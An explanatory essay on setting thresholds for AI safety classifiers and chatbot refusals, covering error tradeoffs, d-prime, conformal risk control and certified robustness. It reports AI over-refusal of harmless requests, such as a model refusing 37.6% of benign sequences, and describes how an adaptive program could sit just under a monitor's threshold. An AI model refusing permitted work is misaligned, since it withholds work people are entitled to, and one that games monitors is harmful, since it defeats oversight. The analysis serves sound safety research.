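A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) measured this for three toxicity classifiers. They built the classifiers from language models of different sizes and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

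| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For BERT and GPT-2, the higher threshold best balances the two kinds of error. The lower one equals the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so it catches all of them. For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. For Llama, the two methods gave the same threshold.

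The lower thresholds didn't guarantee anything about other texts. In Kezins and colleagues' larger set of 10,000 harmful texts, each classifier gave some texts scores between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the table.

When harm is rare, lowering the threshold flags even more harmless posts for each toxic post caught. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities that discuss AI, people labelled 1.8% of a general sample of posts toxic, while an automated detector flagged 3.1%. Suppose BERT's error rates carried over to 1,000 such posts, 18 of them toxic. With a threshold of 0.48, it would miss two or three toxic posts and flag about 59 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.13, it would miss none and flag about 579 harmless ones, so only 3% of flagged posts would be toxic.

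AI companies face the same choice with the classifiers that guard their chatbots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, explains that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity because the model is more capable there, so the classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. They block fewer harmless uses than the earlier Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A company can widen a margin without knowing where harm begins, because it only has to block more of the uses it is unsure about.

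When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, a less capable model takes over. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts the trigger rate at about 5% and defends it, arguing that the realistic alternative was having only the less capable model. That is a fair defence of the release, but it doesn't show that 5% is the right rate.

Early versions of these classifiers had trouble with technical subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones misinterpreted the questions. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), measures how often a system refuses real users' requests in its first week. Computing this rate doesn't require labeling the requests,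 but the rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes.

The chatbots also refuse some requests themselves, and their makers report both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on tests of coding and cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, it reported that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses while refusing fewer harmless requests than almost any other recent model.

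Signal detection theory explains how a system can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to distinguish a model's refusal threshold from how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation is *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*), where *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Moving the threshold raises or lowers *H* and *F* together without changing *d*′.

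We can apply this to *BioFirewall* (2026), which reports how often language models refused to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.3. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.2. Sonnet caught slightly more toxins only because it refused much more readily. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. Calculating these rates requires correct labels, which people have for known toxins but not for the 14 calls a week.

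### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the average rate of some error below a chosen level. It needs *n* labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies the method to the actions of AI agents, the threshold is the highest one for which (errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α, the permitted rate. An error is a case that the system allows even though it is labelled as impermissible.

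Suppose the engineer has 99 past weeks that a panel has labelled, and wants α to be 5%. The rule requires (errors + 1)/100 to be at most 0.05, so she can accept up to 4 errors. If the lowest scores among the weeks labelled harmful are 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.61, she sets the threshold just below 0.61. The chance that the next week passes despite a "harmful" label is then at most 5%.

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning the new week was equally likely to come at any position among the other 99.

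1. Imagine that she already had the new week and its label, and chose the highest threshold with at most 5 errors among all 100 weeks.
2. Exchangeability makes the new week as likely as any other to be one of those errors, so the chance that it is one is at most 5 in 100.
3. Her actual threshold allows at most 4 errors among the first 99 weeks, and so at most 5 among all 100. It therefore can't be higher than the imagined one.
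4. A lower threshold never passes a week that a higher one would flag, so the chance of an error at her actual threshold is also at most 5%.

The guarantee is an average over all weeks, so harmful weeks can still pass often if they are rare. If the panel labelled only 8 of the 99 weeks harmful, the rule would let her pass half of them. To limit the share of harmful weeks that pass, she would have to apply the rule to harmful weeks alone. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends such guarantees to separate groups of cases, for instance by topic, so that good results in one group can't make up for bad ones in another.

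It is also an average over the sets of examples she might have collected, so the error rate for the set she did collect may be above the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which the true error rate stays below the target for all but a small, chosen share of possible sets. This version leads to a more cautious threshold and typically needs more examples.

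Exchangeability is hard to maintain once the program uses the threshold. Suppose the 99 weeks come from human callers, who rarely placed more than 8 calls. A program that phones as often as the classifier allows will repeatedly produce weeks right at the threshold, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. *C-SafeGen* (2026) and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which apply such methods to language models, both state the exchangeability assumption.

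Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the labels. Suppose a lenient panel labels a week harmful only if a debtor receives at least 20 calls. A program that calls every debtor 19 times a week then never makes an error by the panel's standard, but in our example it harms every debtor every week.

### The distance between two lines

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses separate symbols for a classifier's own boundary and the true boundary between the classes. A certified radius is a distance to the classifier's own boundary. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) appears to connect the two boundaries only through labels that somebody had to supply. It certifies a toxicity classifier's verdict only if every possible score lies on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, where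 "correct" means that the verdict matches the example's label.

Kezins and colleagues check a whole region of harm instead of the surroundings of one input. They take the classifier's internal representations of known harmful texts, which are lists of numbers, and draw a box around them. Since the score depends on a weighted sum of those numbers, it is lowest at one corner of the box. If the classifier flags that corner, it flags everything in the box. For the debt collector, the box might run from 22 calls to 40, and the engineer would only have to check 22.

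All three toxicity classifiers failed this test. A classifier could fail only because the box is too big and contains harmless points, but Kezins and colleagues also found real harmful texts that the classifiers had missed. When they replaced the box with a statistical description of the harmful texts, BERT flagged an estimated 55% of that distribution with its higher threshold and 100% with its lower one. These tests are useful for checking whether a classifier catches clear cases. But they define harm by the known examples, so they can't show where harm begins, and the engineer can't use a box from 22 to 40 to tell whether values from 15 to 21 are harmful.

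A certified radius can support a claim about harm if the engineer knows how far the classifier's line could be above the true cutoff. If she knew it was never more than 3 calls above, then any week that passed, and would still have passed with 3 more calls, would have to be harmless. But to know that, she would already have to know something about where the cutoff is. For the classifier that flags weeks with 12 or more calls, she needs only to know from other evidence that 11 calls are harmless. She then knows that every week it passes is harmless, even a week with 11 calls, where one more call would change the verdict.
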